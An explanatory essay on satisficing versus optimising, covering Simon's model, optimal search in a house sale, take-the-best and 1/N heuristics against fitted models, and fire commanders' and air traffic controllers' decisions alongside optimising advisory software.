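# Satisficing and optimising when people work with automation

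## What is satisficing, and how does it differ from optimising?

Satisficing means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping, whereas optimising means choosing the option that scores highest on a stated measure, within stated constraints. The social scientist Herbert Simon set out the idea of satisficing in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), as a more realistic account of human choice than the economic theory that people know all their options and calculate the best one. The difference now matters in practice because much of the software that advises people at work computes an optimum, while the people using it often stop at the first option that works.

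In an invented example from air traffic control, two aircraft, A and B, are converging at the same height, and the rules require a controller to keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart. She turns A so that it passes behind B, which adds 5 miles to A's flight and leaves 8 miles between the aircraft at their closest. Her software recommends a smaller turn that takes A in front of B, which adds only 2 miles and leaves 5.5 miles between them. Both turns meet the rule, but the software has minimised the extra distance within it, while the controller has found a turn that works and gone on to her next pair of aircraft.

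Researchers call such software a decision aid because it recommends an action that a person may accept or reject. Each recommendation is called an advisory. The controller's reliance on the aid is what she does with its advisories. She can follow an advisory, change it or ignore it, and she overrides it if she puts her own decision in its place. Trust is her attitude towards the aid, the expectation that it will help her reach her goal in an uncertain situation. Her trust and reliance don't always match. She may distrust the aid but follow it because she has no time to check, or trust it and still turn A behind B out of habit. Joint performance is the result she and the aid achieve together, compared with what each achieves alone.

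The National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) describes an automated aid whose main purpose was to help controllers optimise the flow of traffic around airports, with fewer delays and more economical flight paths. Westin's doctoral thesis on how controllers receive automated advice, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), notes that the algorithms typically produce a single, mathematically optimal solution. Controllers rely more on heuristics, rules of thumb that use part of the available information, and settle for a solution that is good enough. Westin uses the term "strategic conformance" for the degree to which a machine's solution and apparent method match those of the person it advises.

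This contrast underlies a common explanation of why people and decision aids work badly together. The person and the aid decide differently, so they disagree. The person then loses trust and rejects the advice, and the pair do worse than they could. Westin offers the mismatch as a partial explanation of why controllers have rejected several aids. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) supply the last step in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, warning that low acceptance can leave a tool unused and forfeit its benefits for safety and performance. Any of these steps may fail even if the others hold. Westin also lists some more ordinary explanations for the same rejections: inaccurate predictions of conflicts, unreliable advice and too many false alarms.

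### Simon's model, step by step

Under the theory that Simon wanted to replace, a person making a choice must know the set of options, A, and the set of possible outcomes, S. For each option *a*, she must know which outcomes may follow and the probability P(s) of each. She must also put a value V(s) on every outcome, so that any two can be compared as better, worse or equal. She then multiplies each outcome's value by its probability, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the largest sum. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, in "actual human choice situations of any complexity". He proposed treating the limits on a person's knowledge and powers of calculation as part of the problem to be solved, much as an animal's top speed limits where it can go. *Simon's bounded rationality* (Giarlotta and Petralia, 2024) notes that the name "bounded rationality"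 for this programme came two years later.

Simon's first simplification reduces V(s) from a fine scale to two values, 1 if the outcome is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, the standard an option must reach to count as good enough. In his example, a man selling his house regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. This scale rates $16,000 and $25,000 the same, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon had two answers to this objection. The offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse $16,000 without knowing whether $25,000 will ever come. And if extra money matters less and less beyond a certain point, a two-step scale may approximate the true one fairly well.

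The second simplification reduces how much she has to find out. At the start she has only a rough idea of which options lead where. She picks some outcomes that would satisfy her, then looks for an option whose possible outcomes are all among them. She doesn't need to learn where the other options lead. Simon tried this on two positions from the middle of a chess game. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. By looking for a clearly winning line rather than the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100.

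Optimising and satisficing have different stopping rules. In theory, an optimiser evaluates every option before choosing. Simon's satisficer considers options one at a time and accepts the first satisfactory one, as a chess player who sees a forced mate plays it without looking for another. The order in which options come up therefore affects the choice. Buyers determine that order in a house sale, but Simon admitted that there was no theory to predict the order in which a chess player considers moves.

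A satisficing rule can fail to return an answer, because none of the available options may be good enough, or it can return too many. Adjusting the aspiration level solves both problems. The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, until an option meets it. A person can also keep her standard and look for new options, and Simon thought of persistence as a matter of whether she relies more on searching or on lowering her standard. He had given students and friends a problem in which the pay-off could be a large profit or ruin, depending on an event whose probability nobody could compute. They were very reluctant to limit themselves to the options he gave them and tried to invent safer ones.

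Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a review of more than sixty years of research, boil the basic model down to a short procedure:

1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an option meets or exceeds it, and take that option.
3. If none does within a fixed period, change the level by a set amount and return to step 2.

Satisficing and optimising also differ in how they handle several aims with no common unit, which matters a good deal for the controller. Simon's example is a choice between jobs that differ in salary, climate and prestige. An optimiser has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another, while a satisficer can set a separate standard for each and accept any job that meets every standard.

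Suppose the controller wants at least 7 miles between the aircraft and will accept up to 6 miles of extra flying. The first option she examines is turning A behind B. It meets both standards, so she stops looking. The aid's route leaves only 5.5 miles between the aircraft, so it fails the first standard however much fuel it saves, because she does not trade spacing against extra flying. If she had asked for only 5 miles of spacing, both routes would have passed, and she would have chosen whichever she thought of first.

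A person and an optimising machine can choose different options because the person stopped searching early, or because she applied a standard that the machine's measure leaves out. Only the first reason is a consequence of satisficing. Two optimising programs will also give different answers if one minimises distance and the other maximises spacing. A satisficer may still choose the optimal option if she happens to examine it first.

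An engineer can also build a machine that satisfices. Simon pointed to linear programming, a standard method for planning under limits such as the size of a workforce or the capacity of steel mills. One computation checks whether a plan is feasible, meaning it stays within the limits, and another finds the best feasible plan. If the planner requires the pay-off only to exceed a set amount, rather than to be as large as possible, that requirement becomes one more limit and the feasibility check is enough.

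### How much calculation the environment demands

Simon's 1955 paper dealt mostly with the chooser. His 1956 sequel, in *Psychological Review*, dealt with the chooser's environment and introduced the word "satisficing". As Artinger and colleagues summarise it, the sequel's argument is that an organism with very limited mental powers can survive by satisficing if its rule suits its environment. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, counts the structure of the environment among the most important factors in Simon's theory, although people tend to remember Simon for the limits of the mind.

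An example with invented numbers shows why. An animal can take 100 steps between meals, and each step has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing food within reach. The animal wanders at random and eats the first food it finds. The chance of finding nothing in 100 steps is 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 1 in 38,000. An animal with a map and a plan would walk less but would be hardly any more likely to survive. If food is scarcer, and each step has only a 1 in 100 chance, the same wandering animal finds nothing in 100 steps about 37% of the time, and a map would help it a great deal. How much calculation the animal needs therefore depends on its surroundings and on how long it can go without food.

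The argument is also a reason to be careful when inferring people's reasoning from their behaviour. Simon's *The Psychology of Thinking* describes an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path is irregular and hard to describe, but the complexity comes from the surface of the beach, because the ant just deals with each obstacle as it meets it. A controller's complicated turns over an afternoon may likewise come from applying a few simple rules to complicated traffic. By the same logic, her first workable turn may be all she needs in an empty sky, but in a crowded one it may push aircraft A into the path of a third aircraft.

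### Is satisficing only optimising with search costs counted?

Economists object that someone who stops at a good-enough option may still be optimising. Search takes time and money, and she may have judged correctly that the gain from looking further would not justify them. Her choice then looks less than optimal only if the calculation leaves out the search itself. Many people explain satisficing this way. *Herbert Simon's satisficing life* (2011), a blog essay, does so, but concedes that the explanation is obvious for choosing a restaurant, less so for choosing a university, and perhaps unpersuasive where lives are at stake.

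The economist George Stigler built a theory of markets on the idea in *The Economics of Information* (1961), starting from the fact that sellers charge different prices for the same thing. According to a summary on the blog Healthcare Economist, a buyer should keep collecting prices until the expected saving from one more quotation, multiplied by the quantity she means to buy, equals the cost of getting it. Lippman (2016), in *Search and the development of the economics of information*, calls Stigler's model the first to treat the acquisition of information explicitly. But the best case for the objection to Simon comes from his own 1955 paper, whose appendix derives the optimal acceptance price for a house. Artinger and colleagues give him priority over Stigler for that derivation.

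A hypothetical house sale shows how strong the objection is. Offers arrive one at a time, each equally likely to fall anywhere between $100,000 and $200,000. Each offer costs the seller $2,000 in advertising and lost days, and she cannot go back to an offer she has refused. What is the lowest price she should accept?

If r is the lowest price she should accept, the next offer exceeds r with probability (200,000 − r)/100,000, and when it does, it exceeds r by (200,000 − r)/2 on average. The expected gain from one more offer is the product of the two, (200,000 − r)²/200,000. She should keep searching as long as this gain exceeds the $2,000 cost of another offer. The gain equals the cost when (200,000 − r)² = 400,000,000, which gives r = $180,000. One offer in five is that high, so she waits for five offers on average and spends $10,000 on them. The offers she accepts average $190,000, so she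 nets $180,000 on average.

That the net result equals the acceptance price is no accident. It is Simon's own theorem: the best price to hold out for on any day is the expected value of refusing and carrying on. (His seller pays no fee per offer. She has a last day on which the house is certain to sell, and works backward from it.)

Other acceptance prices do worse, though often not by much:

| Lowest price accepted | Chance that an offer meets it | Offers needed, on average | Average sale price | Average net of search costs |
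|---|---|---|---|---|
| $160,000 | 40% | 2.5 | $180,000 | $175,000 |
| $170,000 | 30% | 3.3 | $185,000 | $178,300 |
| $180,000 | 20% | 5 | $190,000 | $180,000 |
| $190,000 | 10% | 10 | $195,000 | $175,000 |

A satisficer who sets her aspiration at $170,000, perhaps because a neighbour got that much, gives up about $1,700, or less than 1%. Aiming too high can cost more, since an aspiration of $195,000 nets only $157,500. The result also depends on how she searches. Stigler's buyer decides in advance how many prices to collect. If our seller did the same, and could keep every offer open until the end, her best plan would be to gather six and take the highest, for a net of about $173,700. She would net more by considering offers one at a time and accepting the first that reached $170,000.

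The optimiser and the satisficer behave alike here, since each refuses offers until one reaches a threshold. Artinger and colleagues observe that the optimal policy in search theory often takes this form. The objection is therefore partly right, because a person who stops at "good enough" may still be optimising. The two sellers differ in how they arrive at their thresholds.

Simon replied that a seller can use an acceptance price just by comparing it with the offer in front of her, but she needs the probability distribution of all future offers to compute the optimal price, and a real seller rarely has it. He expected her to set quite a high price at first, watch the offers that come in and adjust, without ever calculating a probability.

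If the seller in the example starts at $195,000 and drops her price by $5,000 after every refusal, she nets about $176,200, or 2% less than the optimum. If the market is weaker than everyone believed, with offers from $80,000 to $180,000, she will never sell by sticking to the $180,000 price computed from the old distribution. If she instead keeps lowering her price, she nets about $148,200, compared with the $160,000 she could net with perfect knowledge of the new market. She still needs some sense of the market to choose a starting price. Had she started at $300,000 in the first market, she would have wasted $42,000 on 21 offers before reaching a price that anyone might pay.

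An optimiser could also learn from the offers as they came in, but she would have to refuse some offers to form her estimates, and assume something about the shape of the distribution. Some optimal rules need less information. In the secretary problem, an employer sees candidates in random order and cannot call one back. The employer maximises the chance of hiring the best by passing over the first 37% and then taking the first who is better than all of them. This rule requires only that the employer can rank the candidates seen so far, but the employer must also know how many are coming and care only about getting the very best. Artinger and colleagues cite work by Todd and Miller which found that other goals, such as a high average quality, call for a shorter search.

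Simon had a further reason for resisting the objection. Even when the distribution is known, people often do not know what it will cost to find another option, and when they have several aims they lack weights to combine them. Without these costs and weights, they cannot calculate whether to keep searching. Simon accepted that where pay-offs and search costs are both measurable, it makes sense to speak of an optimal degree of persistence. The objection therefore holds for problems like the textbook house sale, but weakens as less of this information is available.

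Economists can also defend optimising models with Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic so long as its predictions are accurate enough. On this view, sellers may behave *as if* they had computed the optimum. Artinger and colleagues report a study of online used-car prices by Artinger and Gigerenzer (2016), in which a standard equilibrium model fitted the average price and the spread of prices across the market well but failed to predict how a given price changed over time. Simon's rule did predict those changes, since virtually all the dealers started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold. The rule also explains why near-identical cars at one dealership can have different prices, because one has been on sale longer. The *as if* model is adequate for an economist who wants only the market average, but Simon's rule is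 more useful to a designer whose software has to advise one dealer on one car.

### Satisficing as description and as advice

"People satisfice" and "people should satisfice" are separate claims, and evidence for the first does little for the second.

The descriptive claim is about how people decide, so their final choices alone cannot settle it. Researchers have to see the order in which people look at options and when they stop. In a 2011 experiment by Caplin, Dean and Martin, described by Artinger and colleagues, participants had to work out each option's value from a string of positive and negative numbers and indicate at every moment which option they preferred. They moved from worse options to better ones and stopped when one exceeded their aspiration level. This is good evidence for sequential search with a stopping rule, at least in a laboratory task with money at stake. In other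 experiments in the same review, people who could learn through experience came close to an optimal stopping rule, so practice seems to move the threshold towards the optimum when the task repeats and the feedback is clear. Simon never claimed that people always satisfice.

Whether satisficing is good advice depends on how its results compare with those of the alternatives actually open to the person. A seller who knows the distribution of offers in the example should hold out for $180,000. Telling her to accept $170,000 would be bad advice, though it would cost her little. A seller who does not know the distribution cannot compute the optimum, so it is not one of her alternatives. Artinger and colleagues distinguish risk, where the options, outcomes and probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where some of them are not. They conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising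 under risk but can do better under uncertainty. Simon hoped that his definitions would be useful as advice, including for the design of computers, but he also warned that the approximations people use may not be the best ones, even at the level of complexity they can handle.

The controller's turn behind B is likewise evidence of how she decides, but it doesn't show that the aid's shorter route would have served her worse. To conclude from the lower mileage that the aid's route would have served her better, we would need to know that extra distance mattered most and that the software's prediction of both aircraft's positions was accurate to within the half mile it had left to spare.

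## When does a rule of thumb beat a fitted model?

A rule of thumb can predict better than a fitted model if the rule suits the problem and there is too little data to estimate the model's numbers accurately. A fitted model is an equation whose numbers, or parameters, a computer has chosen to match past cases as closely as possible, but its user usually wants to know about a new case.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, has led research comparing how well rules of thumb and statistical models predict on the same problems. He and his colleagues were testing the traditional view in psychology that heuristics save effort at the expense of accuracy, which Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012) describe in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma*. Simon's house seller saves effort by not waiting for further offers, whereas someone using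 one of Gigerenzer's best-known rules already has two options and saves effort by looking up fewer facts about them.

### How take-the-best works

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) describes a rule called take-the-best for questions with two possible answers, such as which of two German cities has more people. The rule uses cues, which are yes-or-no facts that point towards one answer. For instance, a city with a football team in the top league is usually larger than a city without one. A cue's validity is R/(R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers it gives for pairs of cities that differ on it. The football cue has a validity of 87%.

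A person who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one. If she has heard of both, she follows three rules:

1. Search: look up the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stopping: stop at the first cue that is positive for one city and not for the other.
3. Decision: choose the city with the positive cue. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

*One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) gives real data for the similar question of which of two American cities has the higher rate of homelessness. In the table, a 1 means the cue points to a higher rate, and the cues are ordered from most to least valid.

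| | Los Angeles | Chicago | New York | New Orleans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless people per million | 10,526 | 6,618 | 5,024 | 2,671 |
| Rent control | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Few vacant homes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Warm climate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| High unemployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High poverty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Little public housing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the question is about Chicago and New Orleans. The rent control cue has a validity of 90%, but neither city has rent control, so the search moves on to vacant homes. That cue is positive only for Chicago, so the search stops and the answer is Chicago, which is correct. The climate cue would have favoured New Orleans, but take-the-best stops before using it. For Chicago and New York, the search stops at rent control and the answer is New York, which is wrong. Take-the-best is right for five of the six possible pairs of these cities.

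Multiple regression, the standard statistical competitor, gives every cue a weight and adds up the weighted cues, so several weak cues together can outweigh a strong one. Take-the-best never allows this, so nobody has to work out how much warm weather matters relative to rent control, although the restriction looks like a defect.

### Fitting old cases and predicting new ones

Gigerenzer and Goldstein first tried take-the-best on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, which make 3,403 pairs. They simulated people who had heard of different numbers of cities and knew different shares of nine facts about them. Take-the-best was right in 65.8% of cases on average, against 65.7% for regression, and looked up only about 6 of the 20 pieces of information available on each pair. Two other linear models were right in only about 62% of cases, but only because they sometimes chose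 a city the person had never heard of. When the researchers added the recognition rule to those models, the gap disappeared.

This was a test of fit, because Gigerenzer and Goldstein calculated the regression weights from the populations of the same cities they then asked about. It showed that take-the-best could keep up with regression on known cases. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) ran the harder test, on 20 sets of data that covered house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity and school drop-out rates, among other things. The sets had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. The researchers drew half the objects at random, set up each method on the pairs within that half, and then tested it on the other half. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, report the averages:

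| Method | Cues used | Correct on old cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Counting cues, all with equal weight | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue, searched for in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate on old cases, but it lost nine points on new ones, while take-the-best lost four. Take-the-best's three-point lead over regression on new cases is small, and the conditions may have helped it. In the homelessness data, the researchers had reduced five of the six cues to whether a city was above or below the median. That suits a rule that uses yes-or-no facts, but it prevents regression from using the actual unemployment rate.

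Regression's loss is an example of overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in the sample that do not recur. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a demonstration by Martignon and Hoffrage, who changed only the order in which take-the-best looked up its nine cues. Of the 362,880 possible orders, the one that worked best on half of the German cities was less accurate on the other half than the order of validity, which ignores how the cues overlap.

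Statistical methods better than regression did beat take-the-best. Martignon and Laskey (1999) tested a Bayesian network, a model that estimates how the cues depend on each other, on the same 20 problems. On average it predicted new cases better than take-the-best, but by no more than three percentage points, and it needed days of computing time. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer (2005) report that when the learning sample was small in the city problem, take-the-best nearly always predicted better than two computationally intensive methods for building decision trees.

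### Bias, variance and the amount of data

Statisticians explain results like these by splitting a model's expected error into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose someone fits the same model to many samples and uses each fit to predict the same case. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the true value. Variance measures how far the predictions scatter from one sample to the next. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict, so it adds the same amount to every model's error and can be left out of a comparison.

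In an invented example, a simple rule has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 1, for a total error of 5. A flexible model has no bias but a variance of 9, so its error is higher. If variance falls in proportion to the amount of data, then with k times as much data the errors are 4 + 1/k for the rule and 9/k for the model. Both equal 4.5 when the data double. With ten times the data, the model's error is 0.9 and the rule's is 4.1. More data can never bring the rule's error below 4, because they do not reduce its bias. The rule also has to be roughly right. If its squared bias were 9, its error would be 10, higher than the model's even on the original sample.

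Collins's course notes, *Model complexity*, describe a model that weights all cues equally as biased but less affected than regression by random variation in the data. Take-the-best is stable because it uses only the first few cues, which tend to remain highly valid from one sample to another. The formula for squared error applies only loosely to take-the-best, though, because the tests count right and wrong choices. A prediction can be far off and still put two cities in the right order, so a biased rule may choose correctly more often than its squared error suggests.

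None of this requires a model to ignore information, as Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) pointed out in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors*. A Bayesian model starts from a prior, an assumption about the likely answer, and adjusts it in light of the data. The stronger the prior, the less an unusual sample changes the model. They proved that Bayesian models reduce to take-the-best and cue-counting when the prior becomes infinitely strong, and to ordinary regression at the opposite extreme. In their simulations, models between the two extremes predicted best. An earlier critique, *Rationality the Fast and Frugal Way*, argued that simple rules succeed only by approximating rational norms.

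I would be wrong to conclude from the 1999 tests, then, that throwing information away is a virtue in itself.

On small samples, a model with a sensible prior is harder to beat than plain regression. But choosing the strength of that prior takes data and computing, whereas a person can apply the take-the-best rule in her head.

### Ecological rationality

Gigerenzer argues more broadly that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to an environment, an idea he calls ecological rationality. Artinger and colleagues measure it by comparing a heuristic's results, such as profit or predictive accuracy, with those of other strategies in the same environment. The idea is circular unless it can be used to identify in advance which environments suit a heuristic.

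Gigerenzer and colleagues give two such conditions for take-the-best. The first is that each cue's proper weight is larger than all the later weights together, as with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The later cues then can't outweigh an earlier one, so take-the-best makes the same choices as the best linear model with far less work. Four of the 20 data sets had this structure. The second condition is scarce information. Telling N objects apart takes at least log<sub>2</sub> N yes-or-no cues, so eight objects need three. With fewer cues than that, take-the-best is more accurate than counting cues in most environments of fewer than 1,000 objects. When cues are plentiful, counting does better, because many weak cues can outweigh a misleading strong one.

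The accuracy of the recognition rule depends heavily on the environment. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that the German cities known to students in Chicago were larger than the unknown ones in about 80% of comparisons. A student who has heard of half the cities, and knows nothing else about them, can use the rule on the roughly half of pairs where she recognises only one city. She gets 80% of those right and guesses the rest, so she scores 65% overall. If she had heard of every city, she would have to guess every time and would score 50%. Recognition would not help her if the question were about something unrelated to a city's fame.

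The amount of uncertainty also matters. Under risk, as in roulette, the probabilities are known, so a correctly calculated optimum has no variance from estimation. Artinger and colleagues distinguish several harder situations. In one, a person knows every possible outcome but not the probabilities, as when she draws a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours. In another, she cannot list all the outcomes. The statistician Leonard Savage's example was planning a picnic, where something may happen that nobody thought of. In chess, the rules leave nothing unknown, but there are about 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, too many for any computer to search, so machines need shortcuts too.

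The 20 prediction tests cover only part of this range. The researchers drew the old and new cases at random from the same set, so the tests show how well methods predict from small samples when the world is stable. They provide little evidence about how methods perform when the world changes unexpectedly. A simple rule may perform better after such a change, but it may also depend on the cue that stops working.

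### Dividing money equally

Investing is a higher-stakes test. In 1952 Harry Markowitz derived the best way to divide money among assets for an investor who cares only about the average and variance of the return. His method requires estimates of each asset's expected return and variance, and of how each pair of assets moves together. That is 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The 1/N rule of thumb is to divide the money equally among the assets, which requires no estimates.

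DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven datasets. None of the models was consistently better than 1/N in terms of Sharpe ratio (the return above the safe rate divided by its volatility), certainty-equivalent return (the certain return an investor would accept in place of the risky one) or amount of trading.

*1/N* (2006), an earlier draft by DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, gives an example of what goes wrong. Two assets both have an expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and they move almost in step, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio holds half of each. If an investor wrongly estimates the first asset's return at 9%, Markowitz's formula makes the first weight proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 and the second to 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91. Scaled to add up to 100%, the weights are 635% and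 −535%. Because of an error of one percentage point, she would bet more than five times her wealth against an asset with the same true expected return and volatility as the one she is buying.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023. They estimated each portfolio from 120 months of returns, held it for the next month, deducted trading costs and moved forward a month. Their monthly Sharpe ratios for Markowitz's original method show the difference between fit and prediction:

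| Data | Assets | Markowitz, fitted to the same data | Markowitz, on new data | Equal shares, on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 sectors | 11 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 11 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Countries | 9 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| US market and two factor portfolios | 3 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value | 21 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| The same, with three more factor portfolios | 24 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

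Markowitz's method beats equal shares (1/N) on all six data sets when tested on the data used to fit it, but loses on four of them when tested on new data. Its win in the last row is statistically significant, but equal shares had the higher certainty-equivalent return there, at 0.80% a month against 0.34%. No strategy in the replication beat equal shares on every set, although more strategies beat them on some sets than in the original study.

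DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that, with figures typical of the US stock market, Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months of data to overtake 1/N for 25 assets and about 6,000 months for 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Gigerenzer has retold this as a wait of about five hundred years. In *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy*, Collins calls it a great story but finds the research behind it messier.

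A formula in Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, shows how much the wait depends on its assumptions. Let S be the best attainable monthly Sharpe ratio and η the number of assets divided by the number of months of data. With many assets and a long record, the fitted portfolio achieves roughly this fraction of S:

√[(1 − η) / (1 + η/S²)]

Yuan and Zhou set S at about 0.144, close to the figure for the S&P 500, and assume that equal shares achieve 85% of it. With 25 assets and 120 months of data, their formula predicts that the fitted portfolio achieves only about 27% of S. It needs about 3,200 months of data to match equal shares, which agrees with the earlier result. If equal shares achieved only half of S, the fitted portfolio would match them after about 433 months, or 36 years. The estimate of five centuries therefore depends on equal shares being nearly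 optimal. Yuan and Zhou prove that equal shares approach the optimum as the number of assets grows, if a single factor drives all returns and the remaining risks cancel out.

Defenders of optimisation object that an investor knows more than the last ten years of returns. An article in the trade magazine Benefits Canada criticises 1/N for ignoring essential investment knowledge, and recommends optimising with better inputs and an allowance for extreme losses. The objection is fair, because an investor who expects shares to return more than cash cannot use that expectation under 1/N. But DeMiguel and colleagues proposed 1/N as a benchmark, not as a recommendation. They expected optimisation to win when the record of returns is long, the assets are few and the best possible portfolio is much better than an equal split.

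More recent work looks for a compromise between the rule of thumb and the fitted model. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) gives estimation risk as a reason to hold fewer assets, since each one adds parameters to estimate. Yuan and Zhou improve on 1/N by mixing it with a fitted portfolio when there are few assets relative to the data. When there are many, they mix 1/N with portfolios chosen by machine learning, which raises performance substantially if those portfolios are profitable, though they warn that the profits may not last.

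### Systematic errors, and what people actually do

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky took a less favourable view of heuristics. They argued, in a research programme known as heuristics and biases, that rules of thumb lead people into errors in a predictable direction. In their best-known problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman concerned with social justice. Many then judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which cannot be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

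Artinger and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, say that Kahneman and Tversky took the conditions of standard economic theory for granted and treated departures from it as irrational, whereas Simon studied situations where those conditions fail. Todd and Gigerenzer add that logic and probability test only whether judgements are consistent with each other. They prefer to judge a heuristic by its accuracy, speed and economy in the real world. Both sides have a point because they ask different questions. A rule that predicts city sizes well may still produce the Linda error, which is a mistake in any environment. In the bias-variance formula, too, more data does not reduce systematic error.

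Gigerenzer and Goldstein assumed in 1996 that people use take-the-best, and tested only its accuracy. Later experiments found that many people do not follow it consistently, and some keep looking up cues after finding one that separates the options. Final choices are poor evidence of whether a person uses take-the-best. In the table of American cities, counting the 1s gives Los Angeles 6, New York 5, Chicago 4 and New Orleans 3, so a person who counts picks the same city as take-the-best in all six pairs.

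People seem to adjust their rule to their surroundings when they get feedback. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which participants played bank consultants and judged which of two companies was more creditworthy, using six cues such as profitability. They judged 24 pairs without feedback and were then told the right answer for every later pair. Take-the-best was right about 90% of the time for one group, and a weighted sum of all the cues was right about as often for the other. Choices that agreed with take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second. Air traffic controllers get less complete feedback than these participants did. A controller who turns aircraft A behind B sees that her solution worked, but not how the other route would have turned out.

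## Why do optimised solutions differ from experts' choices?

Optimising software and experts often reach different answers because they are solving slightly different problems. The software may treat an uncertain forecast as exact or leave out a goal the expert is trying to meet. Sometimes, though, both are solving the same problem, and it has several good answers.

### How fire commanders choose

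To learn how fire commanders decide quickly with lives at risk, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988), in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, interviewed 26 commanders about 32 difficult incidents. The commanders had 23 years of experience on average. The researchers divided the incidents into 156 decision points, where a commander could have acted differently. At 127 of them (81%), the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. Commanders compared options at only 18, eight of which came from a fire at an oil pumping station that burned for almost a week. At the other 11, the situation was unfamiliar and they had to devise a course of action. About 78% of the decisions took less than a minute.

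Klein calls this process recognition-primed decision making. When commanders recognise a type of fire, they also know which goals are realistic, which signs to watch, what should happen next and what people usually do about it. If they have time, they imagine carrying out the usual action in this building. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the action, and if they can't fix the problem, they move on to the next action that comes to mind. When events don't go as expected, they reconsider what kind of fire it is.

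One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging face down from the metal supports of a road sign, while two of his crew held her arms and legs. He first considered the standard harness, but it fastens from the front, and he could see that turning her over would endanger everyone. He rejected a second type of strap for the same reason, as he could not think of a simple way to attach it differently. Then he remembered the belts that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which fasten easily from behind. He chose the belt in under a minute, without comparing two options. It was too big, and the woman slipped through it, but luckily a crew on a ladder below caught her. The commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists.

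The commander was satisficing, since he took the first option that seemed to work. Klein and colleagues point out that when Simon introduced satisficing, he did not explain how people could find a workable option without generating and evaluating all the possible ones. They answer that experience brings a suitable option to mind, so an expert's first idea is usually reasonable. Lipshitz (1993), in *Decision Making in Action*, notes that in Klein's account people can fail by misreading the situation or by imagining the consequences wrongly. The rope example shows that they can also fail because the best option never comes to mind.

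Klein's own chapter in the same book compares the first study with four later ones:

| People interviewed or observed | Decision points | Decided by recognition |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders, first study | 156 | 80% |
| Experienced fire commanders, second study | 48 | 58% |
| Novice fire commanders, second study | 33 | 46% |
| Wildfire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders in their first days of training | 55 | 42% |
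| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The 80% figure includes trivial decisions. For the harder command decisions alone, the share among experienced commanders fell to 58%. The design engineers relied on recognition more often than not even though they were under no time pressure, so haste can't be the whole explanation.

These figures depend on how the interviewers defined a decision. Many commanders saw no alternative to what they did until an interviewer suggested one, and some were recalling events from years earlier. The first study did not formally check whether two people would classify the same decision the same way, although a later check found agreement of 87% to 94%. In the researchers' favour, they asked first about comparisons between options and looked for other explanations only when a commander could not describe one. They did not grade the decisions, so the high share of decisions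 made by recognition is not evidence that an optimising program would have done worse.

### Controllers' rules of thumb

Air traffic controllers describe their work in similar terms. D'Arcy and Della Rocco interviewed 100 American controllers for *Air Traffic Control Specialist Decision Making and Strategic Planning* (2001). Controllers who handle traffic near airports were more likely than en route controllers to say that they use the first strategy they think of, both when they detect a potential conflict and when they are busy. Most controllers said that they always try to have a backup plan, and the more experienced ones were more likely to say so. But a controller can have a backup plan without working out whether it is better than the first plan.

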